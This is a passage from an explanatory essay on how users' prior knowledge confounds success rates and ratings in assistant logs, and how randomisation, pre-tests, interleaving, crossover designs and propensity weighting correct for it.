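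The closest real counterpart to the terse and step-by-step answers comes from an early question-answering system. In *The Effects of Topic Familiarity on User Search Behavior*, Al-Maskari and Sanderson (2006) had 44 master's students use it to find answers to factual questions, such as when a royal wedding took place. The students saw a list of bare answers for half of their questions, and answers with a sentence or two of surrounding text for the other half. They also said whether they had known the answer beforehand, been familiar with the topic, or had no idea.

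| Share of correct choices | Bare answers | Answers with context |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| Familiar with the topic | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| No idea | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Success rates differed by 26 to 30 points between the top and bottom rows of prior knowledge, but never by more than about 9 points between formats. Suppose 80% of the people in a log who got bare answers already knew the answer and the rest had no idea, with the proportions reversed for people who got answers with context. At the students' success rates, bare answers would appear to work better, succeeding 69% of the time compared with 53% for answers with context. With an even mix of the two groups, the formats would be practically equal, at about 60% and 61%. The students reported their prior knowledge only after searching, and some may have mistakenly thought they already knew an answer they had just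 read, so the real gap between knowledge levels could be somewhat different.

The data in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2027) are often closer to what a developer of AI assistants would have, because the students decided for themselves how to use AI. The students, in a first-year computing course, wrote two short essays on ethical questions. In 2025 AI use was optional. In 2026 the course asked students to write a draft alone and then refine it with an AI tool. For each year, the researchers predicted the second essay's score from the first essay's score and whether the student had used AI for the second.

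In 2025, a student who scored one point higher on the first essay scored about a quarter of a point higher on the second. In 2026, the figure was 0.29 points. AI use made no detectable difference in either year. In 2026, AI users averaged 14.83 out of 16 and non-users 14.50, but more than nine in ten students used AI, so there were few non-users to compare them with. After adjustment, the difference was 0.35 points, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 1.02.

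Earlier scores were the best predictor in the model, but not a strong one. The published test statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34 between scores on the two essays after controlling for AI use. The first essay is also an imperfect measure of prior ability, because most students had used AI for that one too. Inconsistent marking would weaken the correlations further. A developer's log of these essays would contain differences between students that existed before they opened the assistant, and those differences were easier to detect than any effect of using it.

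Prior knowledge can also change which response is better. Education researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*. According to *Rethinking pre-training*, detailed explanations that help novices can distract or even set back people who already know the material. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites a series of studies in which readers who knew little understood a more elaborate text better, while knowledgeable readers got more from a less elaborate one. It also cites a study in which a long verbal explanation of an equation did not help advanced students, who could understand the equation by itself.

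The effect is too inconsistent for a developer to assume that novices always need more explanation. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes the findings as contradictory, with worked examples helping the more knowledgeable students most in one study and the less knowledgeable in another. In the question-answering results, the extra context helped people who partly knew the topic but did little for those who knew nothing about it and presumably needed help most.

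When the effect occurs, there may be no single best response. Suppose that in the compound interest example only 80% of experts succeed with the step-by-step answer, because it bores them and they skip a line. With equal numbers of experts and novices, it still beats the terse answer by 65% to 60%. If four in five users are experts, the terse answer wins by 78% to 74%. Neither comparison is confounded, and in each case the answer with the higher average is the right one for that mix of users, but experts in the first case and novices in the second would do better with the other answer.

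### When the experts' advantage cancels

Experts and novices often write different prompts. Someone who asks for the effective annual rate at 4% nominal with monthly compounding probably knows the subject, while someone who asks for an explanation of interest "like I'm twelve" probably doesn't. People who send the first prompt will succeed more often whatever the assistant replies, but this difference alone does not mislead training.

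To see why, suppose the users' knowledge adds the same amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt. The optimum of the penalised objective becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}}
= \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. In the first section's scenario, the probability of the worked example would still rise to about 65% at $\beta = 0.5$ if the rewards were 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0. The result holds for this objective but not for every method that learns from single labels. In KTO, for instance, the baseline is policy-wide, so a prompt whose responses are nearly all labeled "desirable" can affect training differently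 from a prompt with mixed labels.

People who send exactly the same prompt can also differ in knowledge. By Bayes' rule, the mix of users who got a particular response is

$$P(u\mid x,y) = P(u\mid x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x,u)}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

If the assistant sees only the prompt and draws its response at random, experts and novices have the same chance of getting $y$. The fraction is then 1, and the users who receive each response are a random sample of those who sent the prompt. So when two people send an ordinary assistant the same prompt, the result is something like a small randomised experiment.

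The fraction is guaranteed to be 1 only if the prompt $x$ contains everything the model received, including earlier messages and any hidden instructions. If the model's input included a user's earlier mention of a finance degree but the developer trains on the last message alone, the fraction may differ from 1. Long prompts also rarely occur twice in a log, so a reward model has to learn from similar prompts instead of identical ones, and it may misattribute the experts' advantage.

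### When it doesn't cancel

Memory and user profiles are the most obvious reason different kinds of users get different responses. An assistant that remembers a user's profession may answer an accountant briefly and a schoolchild at length, even when both type the same words. Users have reason to want this. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated responses to questions they had asked in an earlier study. They rated responses tailored to their self-reported expertise nearly the same as responses tailored to the system's prediction of it (averages of 4.01 and 3.98), and they rated responses that ignored their expertise significantly lower.

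A company that adds such a feature will get a log much like the invented one, in which mostly experts received terse answers. It can keep the user's profile in the training record as part of the prompt, so that it compares accountants with other accountants. But the better the feature works, the fewer accountants will have received the long answer, which leaves less data for that comparison.

Users also choose which model they use, and that choice can depend on what they know. Someone familiar with several models may choose one for its brevity, while a beginner keeps the default. If the developer pools their logs, it will credit the brief model with successes that came from its users' knowledge. Pooling logs from different periods can cause the same error, for example if specialists were the main users of an early version and the general public arrived after an update.

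The distortion from the regenerate button is less obvious, because the assistant may have given everyone the same kind of answer at first. Suppose 500 experts and 500 novices all receive the step-by-step answer. The novices keep it, but 300 of the experts find it tedious and regenerate, and they get the terse answer. With the success rates from the table, 90% of those 300 people succeed, compared with only 62% of the 700 who kept the first answer. If the log keeps only the final response, the terse answer would therefore appear 28 points better, even though it is worse for both groups.

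Training a model to imitate only successful chats causes a separate problem, even if the assistant assigns its answers to users at random. In the example, 910 of 1,000 experts and 400 of 1,000 novices would then succeed. The developer keeps only these 1,310 chats, so experts make up half of the users but 69% of the training examples. For any one prompt, the filter still favours the better response. But the kinds of prompt that novices write make up a much smaller share of the training data, and a larger share of the responses have the tone and assumed knowledge that suit experts.

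The least visible problem arises inside the reward model. Assistants tend to answer technical prompts in technical language, so the style of the response mirrors the style of the prompt. Take a simple reward model that scores how technical each of them is:

$$\hat r(x,y) = a\,t(x) + b\,t(y),$$

where $t$ is 1 for technical text and 0 for plain text. Suppose that style makes no difference to anybody's success, but that the people who write technical prompts succeed more often, by 2 points on the reward model's scale. The correct weights are $a=2$ and $b=0$. If technical prompts always got technical responses and plain prompts plain ones, however, any weights that add up to 2 would fit the log equally well. The usual penalty on large weights would settle on $a=1$ and $b=1$.

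The term $a\,t(x)$ cancels when the developer trains the policy, since every response to a prompt shares it. The term $b\,t(y)$ doesn't cancel, so when a novice asks a plain question, a technical answer gets one point more than a plain one. This multiplies the technical answer's odds by 2.7 at $\beta=1$, and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Real reward models are much more complicated, but they can also credit the response for an effect of the prompt. Meta's heart reward model similarly gave farewells credit they hadn't earned.

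A developer can randomly give some experts plain answers and some novices technical ones, so that answer style doesn't depend on users' prior knowledge. Alternatively, the developer can measure that knowledge with a short test before the response.

### Labels from people who would have succeeded anyway

Experts' outcome labels can be nearly useless for comparing responses, even when each response goes to the same number of experts. In the example, the step-by-step answer raises the experts' success rate from 90% to 92%, and the novices' from 30% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3,200 experts for each answer, but only about 90 novices. People who nearly always succeed have little room to do better, which is called a *ceiling effect*.

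The prompt-level cancellation removes a constant that knowledge adds to every reward, but it doesn't solve this problem, because here knowledge also shrinks the difference between the rewards. With success rates as rewards and $\beta=0.1$, training on prompts that only experts send would multiply the odds of the better answer by 1.2, compared with 7.4 for prompts that only novices send. An assistant trained this way may learn quite well how to help novices but hardly change for experts, although experts might still care about speed or having to read less.

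Scores on real outcome measures can be close to the maximum for most users. The average second essay in the 2026 course scored about 14.8 out of 16, which leaves little room for a good assistant to look better than a mediocre one. Shakil and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no advantage from AI. They also mention that students used AI mainly for grammar and style, while most of the marks were for reasoning, evidence and reflection, so the essays might not have shown much benefit even with stricter marking.

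There is also a floor effect, where users know too little to succeed even with a good response. Someone who has never learned percentages may fail the compound interest problem after the best explanation anyone could write in one message. Outcome labels are most informative for users who could either succeed or fail, and which users those are depends on the difficulty of the task. A developer could give experts harder problems, but in ordinary use people choose their own.

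Experts can also hide an assistant's mistakes. If an explanation gives the wrong exponent, someone who knows the formula will notice, correct it and still solve the problem, while a novice will copy the error. A flawed response can therefore have a high success rate if most of its readers can fix it.

### Ratings depend on knowledge too

Explicit ratings have the same problem, because what users already know affects their ratings too. If a thumbs-up replaces success in the formula above, the bias takes the same form, but its direction may change. The expert who spots the wrong exponent will probably press thumbs-down and succeed anyway, while the novice may press thumbs-up and fail.

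Suppose 30% of experts and 85% of novices approve of this response, 90% of experts and 20% of novices solve the problem, and approval is unrelated to success within each group. With equal numbers of experts and novices, 38% of the people who approved succeed, compared with 78% of those who didn't. This correlation comes entirely from mixing the groups, but a developer looking at the combined figures might conclude that people like what harms them. Comparisons of ratings with outcomes across different users need to rule out this effect, as the Harvard physics experiment did, before anyone concludes that the ratings are misleading.

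People also judge relevance by different criteria when they know less about a topic, as Wen, Ruthven and Borlund (2006) found among searchers in *Effects on topic familiarity on online search behaviour*. According to *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008), paid generalists who rated search results for specialised queries gave shallower and less accurate ratings than experts in the field. The generalists also disagreed more often about what the query meant, so some of them were in effect rating results for a different query.

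In the question-answering experiment, about three quarters of the students preferred answers with context, and they were more confident when they had it. But the context raised accuracy by less than three points for students who had no idea of the answer. Al-Maskari and Sanderson don't break the preferences down by knowledge, so we can't tell whether the students who preferred context were the ones it helped. A sentence of supporting text may just make an answer look more trustworthy to someone who can't check it.

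Having one person compare two responses removes the effect of how strictly that person rates, but not the effect of experts and novices wanting different things. If 80% of experts but 25% of novices prefer the terser of two explanations, it will win 69% of comparisons when four in five annotators are experts, and 36% when four in five are novices.

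## What can be fixed by the way the data are collected?

In the compound interest log, the terse answer looked almost 20 points better because experts received it more often than novices. A developer can prevent this by assigning answers at random. If that isn't possible, the developer can test what people know before they read an answer, or have the same person try both answers.

### Letting chance pick the response

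Suppose the assistant flips a coin for each of the 2,000 people to decide whether to give the terse answer or the step-by-step one. About 500 experts and 500 novices then get each kind of answer, and about 60% of people succeed with the terse answer and 71% with the step-by-step one. This ranks the two answers correctly without anyone having to identify the experts.

If a coin flip determines which answer each user gets, the groups who get each answer have the same mix of knowledge on average, so differences in knowledge no longer bias the comparison. The same is true of motivation, reading speed and anything else about users that was settled before the coin flip, whether or not it was measured.

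Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe the same idea in terms of potential outcomes. Person $i$ would have outcome $Y_i(1)$ with a new version of a product and $Y_i(0)$ with the old one, and the developer wants the average difference:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big].$$

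Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. But if each person gets a version at random, each group is a random sample of everyone, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of $\tau$.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but in any one experiment chance may put a few more experts in one group. With 1,000 people per answer, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A developer who fears that the step-by-step answer is worse can show it to only 10% of users. The estimate is still unbiased if everyone has the same 10% chance of seeing that answer, but the margin of error grows to about 7 points.

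Randomly assigning responses to people who send the same prompt also helps the reward model. The simple reward model in the last section couldn't separate the effect of a technical prompt from that of a technical response, because the two always occurred together. If both kinds of prompt get technical responses half the time and plain ones the other half, only the correct weights fit the data.

The coin flip makes the average reliable, but the average may not hold for every group. The 11-point advantage is an average of 2 points for experts and 20 for novices. An answer that bores experts can still do better on average, and a developer who hasn't measured users' knowledge would have no sign that it was hurting experts.

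What people do after the coin flip can also bring the bias back. Suppose the developer measures success with a quiz, and everyone takes it except half of the novices who would have failed it after a terse answer. The terse answer's measured success rate then rises from 60% to 73%, and it again looks better than the alternative. For the same reason, the developer has to count people under the first answer they received, even if they pressed the regenerate button.

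Random assignment can also be used to compare ways of giving help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or an AI tutor they could use without restrictions. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. Comparing students through ordinary usage logs could easily have produced a different result, because students who choose to read first probably differ from those who don't.

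### Randomising whole classes

Sometimes the only practical option is to randomise groups rather than individuals. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a University of Maryland trial in the autumn of 2025 that randomised 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students. The researchers put instructors of the same or similar courses into blocks and randomised within each block. Some instructors' classes got an AI tutor based on GPT-4o that drew on the course materials, and the rest carried on as usual.

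Across all courses, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.29 standard deviations lower than students without it, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. Counting only the blocks with sections of the same course, their grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower. This second comparison is fairer, because a block of similar courses might pair an easy one with a hard one, and their grades would differ even if the tutor had no effect. But it drops some of the instructors and students, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the fairer comparison and how much from the different sample.

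Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts the result altogether, mainly because only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor, and about 40% of those users had only one session. If the tutor harmed only its users, their scores would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations each to lower the overall average by 0.37, which is hard to believe.

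Access might have affected the other students indirectly, for example if their instructors taught differently. Chance is another possibility, since a few strict graders in the same group could lower its average considerably, however many students they teach. Chance is much less of a problem for an assistant that randomises each response separately, because it makes thousands of random assignments instead of 30.

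Comparing the students who used the tutor with those who didn't would not have been better. Students with higher high school grades generally used it less, though not all of these differences were significant. The users would have included more of the weaker students, so the tutor would have looked worse than it was.

### Testing users before they read

A developer who can't randomise, or who wants to know which users an answer helps, can give people a short test first. The *raw gain* is the score after the response minus the score before it, and the *normalised gain* divides this by the room left for improvement:

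$$\text{raw gain} = \text{post} - \text{pre}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{1-\text{pre}}.$$

Normalised gain comes from physics teaching. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class whose score rises from 44% to 63%. The class gained 19 of the 56 points available, so its normalised gain is 0.34.

Suppose 85% of the experts and 20% of the novices could have solved the compound interest problem before they saw an answer. The table shows the gains in the original log, where experts mostly got terse answers, and in a balanced population with equal numbers of experts and novices. The normalised gains use group averages, as Hake's do.

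| | Terse answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain in the log | 0.06 | 0.254 |
| Raw gain in a balanced population | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Normalised gain in the log | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Normalised gain in a balanced population | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Raw gain and normalised gain both rank the answers correctly, but both misstate the size of the difference. In the log, raw gain overstates the advantage of the step-by-step answer by about three quarters, because novices improve more with either answer and most of them received the step-by-step one. Normalised gain understates the advantage by more than a quarter.

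Even when raw gains rank the two answers correctly, that is partly luck. If both answers raised experts' success by 5 points and novices' by 30, they would be equally good, but the raw gains in the log would be 10 points for the terse answer and 25 for the step-by-step one. It's safer to use the pre-test to separate experts from novices, compare the answers within each group, and then average the two differences, weighted by each group's share of the whole population.

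Education researchers disagree about whether normalised gain is fair to groups that start at different levels. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) compares it with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores, using tests from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. Across courses, the average pre-test score correlated at 0.43 with normalised gain and at −0.11 with Cohen's *d*. Men usually had higher pre-test scores than women, and they had the larger normalised gain in 33 of 43 courses but the larger Cohen's *d* in only 22.

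Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain favours groups with high pre-test scores. But a correlation with the pre-test doesn't prove bias, because well-prepared students may really learn more. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) cites an argument by Coletta and colleagues that the apparent bias may come from leaving out other predictors, such as scientific reasoning ability.

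The formula causes more trouble when applied to individual users. On a 20-question test, an expert who slips from 19 correct answers to 18 has a normalised gain of −1, while a novice who slips from 4 to 3 has a gain of about −0.06. For an expert who starts with a perfect score, the gain is undefined, and it comes out at minus infinity after any mistake on the second test. A developer who used individual normalised gains as rewards would let experts' careless mistakes dominate training. This problem is relevant to AI tutors such as EDUARDO, which uses normalised gain.

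The pre-test score also depends partly on luck. Someone who misreads two questions will probably do better next time, whatever explanation they get in between. This is called *regression to the mean*. If the assistant gives step-by-step answers to everyone with a low score, those answers will look more effective than they are, because some of those people were unlucky the first time and would probably have improved anyway.

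Taking a test can teach people too. *Evidence-Based Learning Strategies in Medicine Using AI* describes experiments by Kornell and colleagues in which people who tried to answer questions before studying the material later gave more correct answers than people who only read it. If everyone takes the pre-test and the developer assigns responses at random, this extra learning mostly cancels out when the responses are compared. The pre-test might still help one response more than the other, for instance if a terse response is enough for someone who has just struggled with the problem but not for most people. The developer can check for this by giving the pre-test to a random half of the users.

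The biggest drawback is probably that most people open an assistant to get an answer and don't want to take a quiz. Even in the college courses that Nissen and colleagues studied, 42% of the students had no usable score for one of the two tests. Users of a commercial assistant would have less reason to finish both, and those who did probably wouldn't be typical.

### When gains and regression disagree

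A developer who has pre-test and post-test scores can compare the average gains of people who got different kinds of answer, or fit a regression that predicts the post-test score from the pre-test score and the kind of answer. The regression in effect compares people who started with the same score. The two analyses can contradict each other, which is known as *Lord's paradox*.

*Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) retells Frederick Lord's 1967 example. A university weighs its students in September and again in June, and the average weight hasn't changed for either the men or the women. One statistician compares the average changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, and finds that the men gained more.

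The same thing can happen with explanations. Suppose a terse answer and a step-by-step answer are equally good, but the people who got the terse one averaged 80 on the pre-test and those who got the step-by-step one averaged 40. With either answer, a person's expected post-test score is 40 plus 0.6 times their pre-test score. The terse group's average then rises from 80 to 88 and the step-by-step group's from 40 to 64, so comparing gains makes the step-by-step answer look 16 points better.

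Regression gives the right answer if the pre-test has no measurement error, because it correctly predicts that a 40-point head start will leave a 24-point gap. But suppose a fifth of the variation in pre-test scores within each group is random error. The error flattens the estimated slope from 0.6 to 0.48, so the regression predicts a gap of only 19.2 points, and the other 4.8 points wrongly appear to be an effect of the terse answer.

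In general, let $\tau$ be the true advantage of one answer, $\Delta$ the difference between the two groups' average pre-test scores, $\beta$ the true slope, and $\lambda$ the share of the variation in pre-test scores that isn't random error. The estimated advantages are

$$\hat\tau_{\text{gain}} = \tau - (1-\beta)\,\Delta, \qquad \hat\tau_{\text{regression}} = \tau + \beta(1-\lambda)\,\Delta.$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, the two errors have opposite signs. If the answer is picked at random, $\Delta$ is zero on average and both methods give the right result.

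Tennant and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated Lord's example with a true effect of 6 kg. Comparing changes gave an estimate of 0 kg, and regression gave 7.8 kg. Averaging two September weighings lowered the regression estimate to 7.0 kg, so a second pre-test is worth having if users will put up with it.

They consider change scores unreliable whenever the starting score affects which treatment people get. This describes an assistant that adapts its answers to what users know, so regression is usually the better choice there. It does need some experts and some novices to have received each answer, and other confounders can still distort it. (If the assistant chose its answers from the pre-test score alone, random error in that score does no harm, because people with the same score then differ only by luck.)

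In a randomised experiment, the choice between comparing final scores, comparing gains and regressing on the pre-test mainly affects precision. In the computing course that Shakil and colleagues studied, scores on the two essays correlated at roughly 0.3. At that correlation, and with equally spread scores, gains have 40% more variance than final scores, so subtracting the pre-test makes the estimate less precise. Regression on the pre-test reduces the variance by 9% compared with using final scores alone.

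### Showing both responses at once

A developer can show the same person both responses instead of measuring how users differ. This works for opinions, since the person can say which answer they prefer, but not for most outcomes. If a student reads two explanations of compound interest and then solves a problem, the developer can't tell which one helped.

Search engines get around this with *interleaving*, which merges two lists of results and records what people choose. Zhang and colleagues built a version for Airbnb. Suppose the current system ranks five listings *a, b, c, d, e* and a new system ranks *b, c, a, f, g*. A coin flip decides which system goes first in each pair, in this case the current one. It adds *a*, and the new system adds *b*. The next listing from both is *c*, which goes into the list without counting for either. The next pair is *d* and *f*, so the merged list is *a,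 b, c, d, f*. If the user books *f*, the booking counts as a win for the new system.

In interleaving, every user chooses between the two systems, so differences between users largely cancel and the test needs far less data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it needs about a fiftieth of the traffic of an ordinary randomised experiment. When they tested a deliberately bad system that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of users, while the ordinary experiment took weeks. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across 10 experiments.

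According to *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023), interleaving has this advantage when people's decision to stop looking depends on how relevant the results are. That condition plausibly holds for someone who books a room and then leaves the site.

In 29 comparisons at Airbnb, interleaving agreed with the ordinary experiment 82% of the time. One of the disagreements involved a system that gave up some booking probability for another goal. People who saw only its list booked as often as before, but in the merged list, its listings appeared beside more attractive ones from the current system and lost badly. An assistant's answers could suffer in the same way, since a short answer may be all a user needs but seem low-effort next to a long one.

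A developer could interleave lists of sources or suggested follow-up questions, but not sentences from two explanations. Airbnb also has a method that produces both lists, shows the user only one, and checks where the listing they booked ranked in the other. This method works only if the same item appears in both lists, and two models will almost never write the same explanation.

### One response after the other

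A *crossover* trial gives each person both treatments in random order. Each person is compared with themselves, so lasting differences between people cancel out. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a crossover trial can be as precise as an ordinary trial while using half as many people or fewer. People may do better or worse the second time for reasons unrelated to the treatments, such as practice, but this effect cancels out if equal numbers of people get each order.

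The main problem with crossover trials is *carry-over*, where the first treatment still has an effect during the second. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, considers these trials suitable for treatments with temporary effects on stable conditions such as asthma. Doctors can wait for a drug to wear off, but waiting is hardly practical when an assistant has taught someone how compound interest works. *Cross-over designs* makes a similar point about teaching and speech therapy, which aim at lasting change.

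In the example, 30% of novices succeed after a terse answer and 50% after a step-by-step one. Suppose that those who succeed the first time succeed again, and that the others respond to the second answer as if it were their first. Then 65% succeed the second time in either order. Averaged over both orders, the success rate is 47.5% for the terse answer and 57.5% for the step-by-step one. Carry-over has therefore reduced the measured difference to 10 points, half the true difference of 20.

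A developer who expects carry-over should decide, before seeing the data, to use only the first answers. Cochrane warns that statisticians have discredited the two-stage approach of testing for carry-over and using only the first answers if there seems to be any, because chance differences between the groups at the start also affect the test.

Another solution is to change the topic between lessons. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active learning class in a study of 194 physics students, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). KQED reports that half the students learned one topic from the tutor while the rest went to class, and the groups swapped the following week. One lesson was on surface tension and the other on fluid flow, and students took short tests before and after each.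 They learned more with the tutor in both lessons.

Knowing about surface tension probably doesn't help a student much with fluid flow, but the student might still learn in the first week how to get better explanations from the tutor. Changing the topic also means that the effect of prior knowledge no longer cancels out within each person. An accountant who gets a terse answer about interest and a step-by-step one about contract law is an expert in the first topic and may well be a novice in the second. The developer therefore has to randomise which topic gets which style of answer, and needs enough users for these differences to average out.

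## What can be fixed by statistical correction afterwards?

If the answers in an existing log weren't assigned at random, the developer can still correct the success rates as long as the log records what each user knew. If it doesn't, the developer has to infer users' knowledge from other evidence, and fairly small errors in that inference can leave the worse answer with the higher success rate even after correction.

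### Giving the rarer users more weight

In the compound interest log, 800 of the 1,000 experts and 200 of the 1,000 novices got the terse answer. Those 200 novices have to stand in for all 1,000, so each should count five times, while each of the 800 experts should count 1.25 times. Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting*. The propensity here is the probability $e(y\mid u)$ that a user with knowledge $u$ gets response $y$, and the weight is one divided by it. With $N$ users in the log, the estimated success rate of response $y$ is

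$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\frac{z_i}{e(y\mid u_i)},$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if user $i$ succeeded and 0 if not. After the terse answer, 720 experts and 60 novices succeeded. After the step-by-step answer, 184 experts and 400 novices did. The estimates are

$$\frac{720/0.8+60/0.2}{2000}=0.60 \quad\text{(terse)},\qquad \frac{184/0.2+400/0.8}{2000}=0.71\quad\text{(step-by-step)}.$$

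Weighting each user in the sum by $1/e$, where $e$ is the probability that the user enters it, gives the success rate that each answer would have if everyone got it. This works because each user then counts once on average.

The log has to record everything that affects both which response people get and how well they do. In this example, that is only the user's knowledge. Every kind of user must also sometimes get every kind of response. If no novice had received the terse answer, there would be nobody to give extra weight to. If ten had, each would count 100 times, and the terse answer's estimated success rate would have a margin of error of at least 14 percentage points.

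Developers can cap the weights to make the estimate steadier, but this brings back some of the bias. If each user's weight were capped at 2 in the example, the weighted averages would be 73% for the terse answer and 62% for the step-by-step one, again wrongly ranking the terse answer higher.

Weighting individual responses is harder than weighting two kinds of answer. To estimate how a new policy would do from an old policy's log, the developer can multiply each outcome by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But if the new policy makes each word of a 200-word response 5% more likely, that response gets a weight of more than 17,000. A few long responses can dominate the estimate.

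*Doubly robust* estimation combines the weights with a second model, $\hat m(y,u)$, which predicts the success rate of users with knowledge $u$ after response $y$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m(y,u_i)+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y_i=y\}}{\hat e(y\mid u_i)}\big(z_i-\hat m(y,u_i)\big)\right].$$

The method predicts everyone's outcome, then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors for those who got $y$. Suppose the outcome model leaves out users' knowledge and predicts 78% for everyone who gets the terse answer, but the propensities are right. Experts do better than predicted and novices do worse, and the weighted errors average −18 points, so the estimate is 60%. The estimate is also 60% if the outcome model is right but the developer wrongly assumes that everyone had a 50% chance of getting the terse answer. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate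 stays at 78%.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies these ideas to training on texts with one numerical outcome each. It presents an unbiased training objective and a doubly robust version with lower variance. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for preference pairs. Its method converges on the right answer if either the model of people's preferences or the estimate of the starting policy is correct. Neither doubly robust method corrects for an unrecorded confounder, because then both models are wrong.

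### When the record of knowledge is wrong

Suppose the developer sorts users into experts and novices with a short test that misclassifies 20% of each group. Of the 1,000 people who got the terse answer, 680 now count as experts and 320 as novices.

| | Terse answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success among those labelled experts | 86.5% | 71% |
| Success among those labelled novices | 60% | 52.5% |
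| Average of the two | 73% | 62% |

Adjustment has narrowed the terse answer's false lead from almost 20 points to less than 12, but the terse answer still wrongly ranks above the step-by-step one. Many of the users the test classified as novices who got the terse answer are really experts, and their successes still count in its favour. In this example, the step-by-step answer would come out ahead only if the test misclassified fewer than about 7% of users.

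If the developer knows the test's error rate, perhaps from giving a small sample of users a longer test, it can correct for the errors. Let $E$ be the true number of experts who got the terse answer. The test labels 80% of them experts, along with 20% of the novices, so $0.8E+0.2(1000-E)=680$ and $E=800$. The same calculation on the users who succeeded gives 720 experts, so the experts' success rate was 90%. This works only if the test's errors are unrelated to success. That might not hold for the Java programmers in the search experiment who could recognise a correct answer but not produce one, since experts whom a test mistakes for novices may also do worse than other experts.

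Usually there is no test of what users know, and the best evidence is how they write. The developer can have a language model estimate knowledge from the prompt, or adjust for the prompt's text directly. *DoubleLingo* (Veljanovski and Wood-Doughty) adjusts for the text directly using *double machine learning*, in which one model predicts the outcome from the text and another predicts which treatment the person got. The developer then checks whether the unexplained part of the treatment is correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome. If technical prompts always get technical answers, the text fully predicts the treatment and the method can't estimate the treatment's effect.

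A prompt is a noisy measure of a user's knowledge, because experts also ask low-effort questions. *Proximal causal inference with text data* describes a method to correct for this that requires two noisy measures. Two language models each predict the missing variable from a different piece of text written before the treatment. If the predictions fail a statistical check, the analysis stops.

The compound interest log shows how two bad guesses can do what one can't. Suppose each guess is wrong for 20% of users and the errors are unrelated. Among the 680 terse-answer users whom guess A labels experts, guess B labels 520 experts and 160 novices, and 588 succeeded. Among the 320 whom guess A labels novices, guess B splits them 160 to 160, and 192 succeeded. The developer looks for two scores, $h_E$ and $h_N$, to attach to guess B's labels so that the totals match the successes:

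$$520\,h_E+160\,h_N=588,\qquad 160\,h_E+160\,h_N=192.$$

The solution is $h_E=1.1$ and $h_N=0.1$. Guess B labels half of all users experts, so the average score over everyone is 0.60, the correct success rate for the terse answer. The same steps give 0.71 for the step-by-step answer, and the developer never had to know the error rate. (The scores aren't probabilities, so one can exceed 1. A true expert's average score is $0.8\times1.1+0.2\times0.1=0.9$, which is the experts' real success rate.)

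The two guesses must not share errors, as they would if similar models made both from the same prompt. Guess A may be related to success only through knowledge, and the text used for guess B must not influence which response the user gets. If the assistant reads the prompt and adapts its style to it, the prompt can't be used for guess B. An old message on a related topic might work, provided the assistant no longer has access to it.

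### Why later messages can't be used

Judging a user's expertise from the whole conversation gives the developer more text to work with, but it can mistake a novice for an expert. A novice who has just read a good explanation of compound interest may start writing about principal and compounding periods. The developer would then give the explanation no credit for what the novice learned from it.

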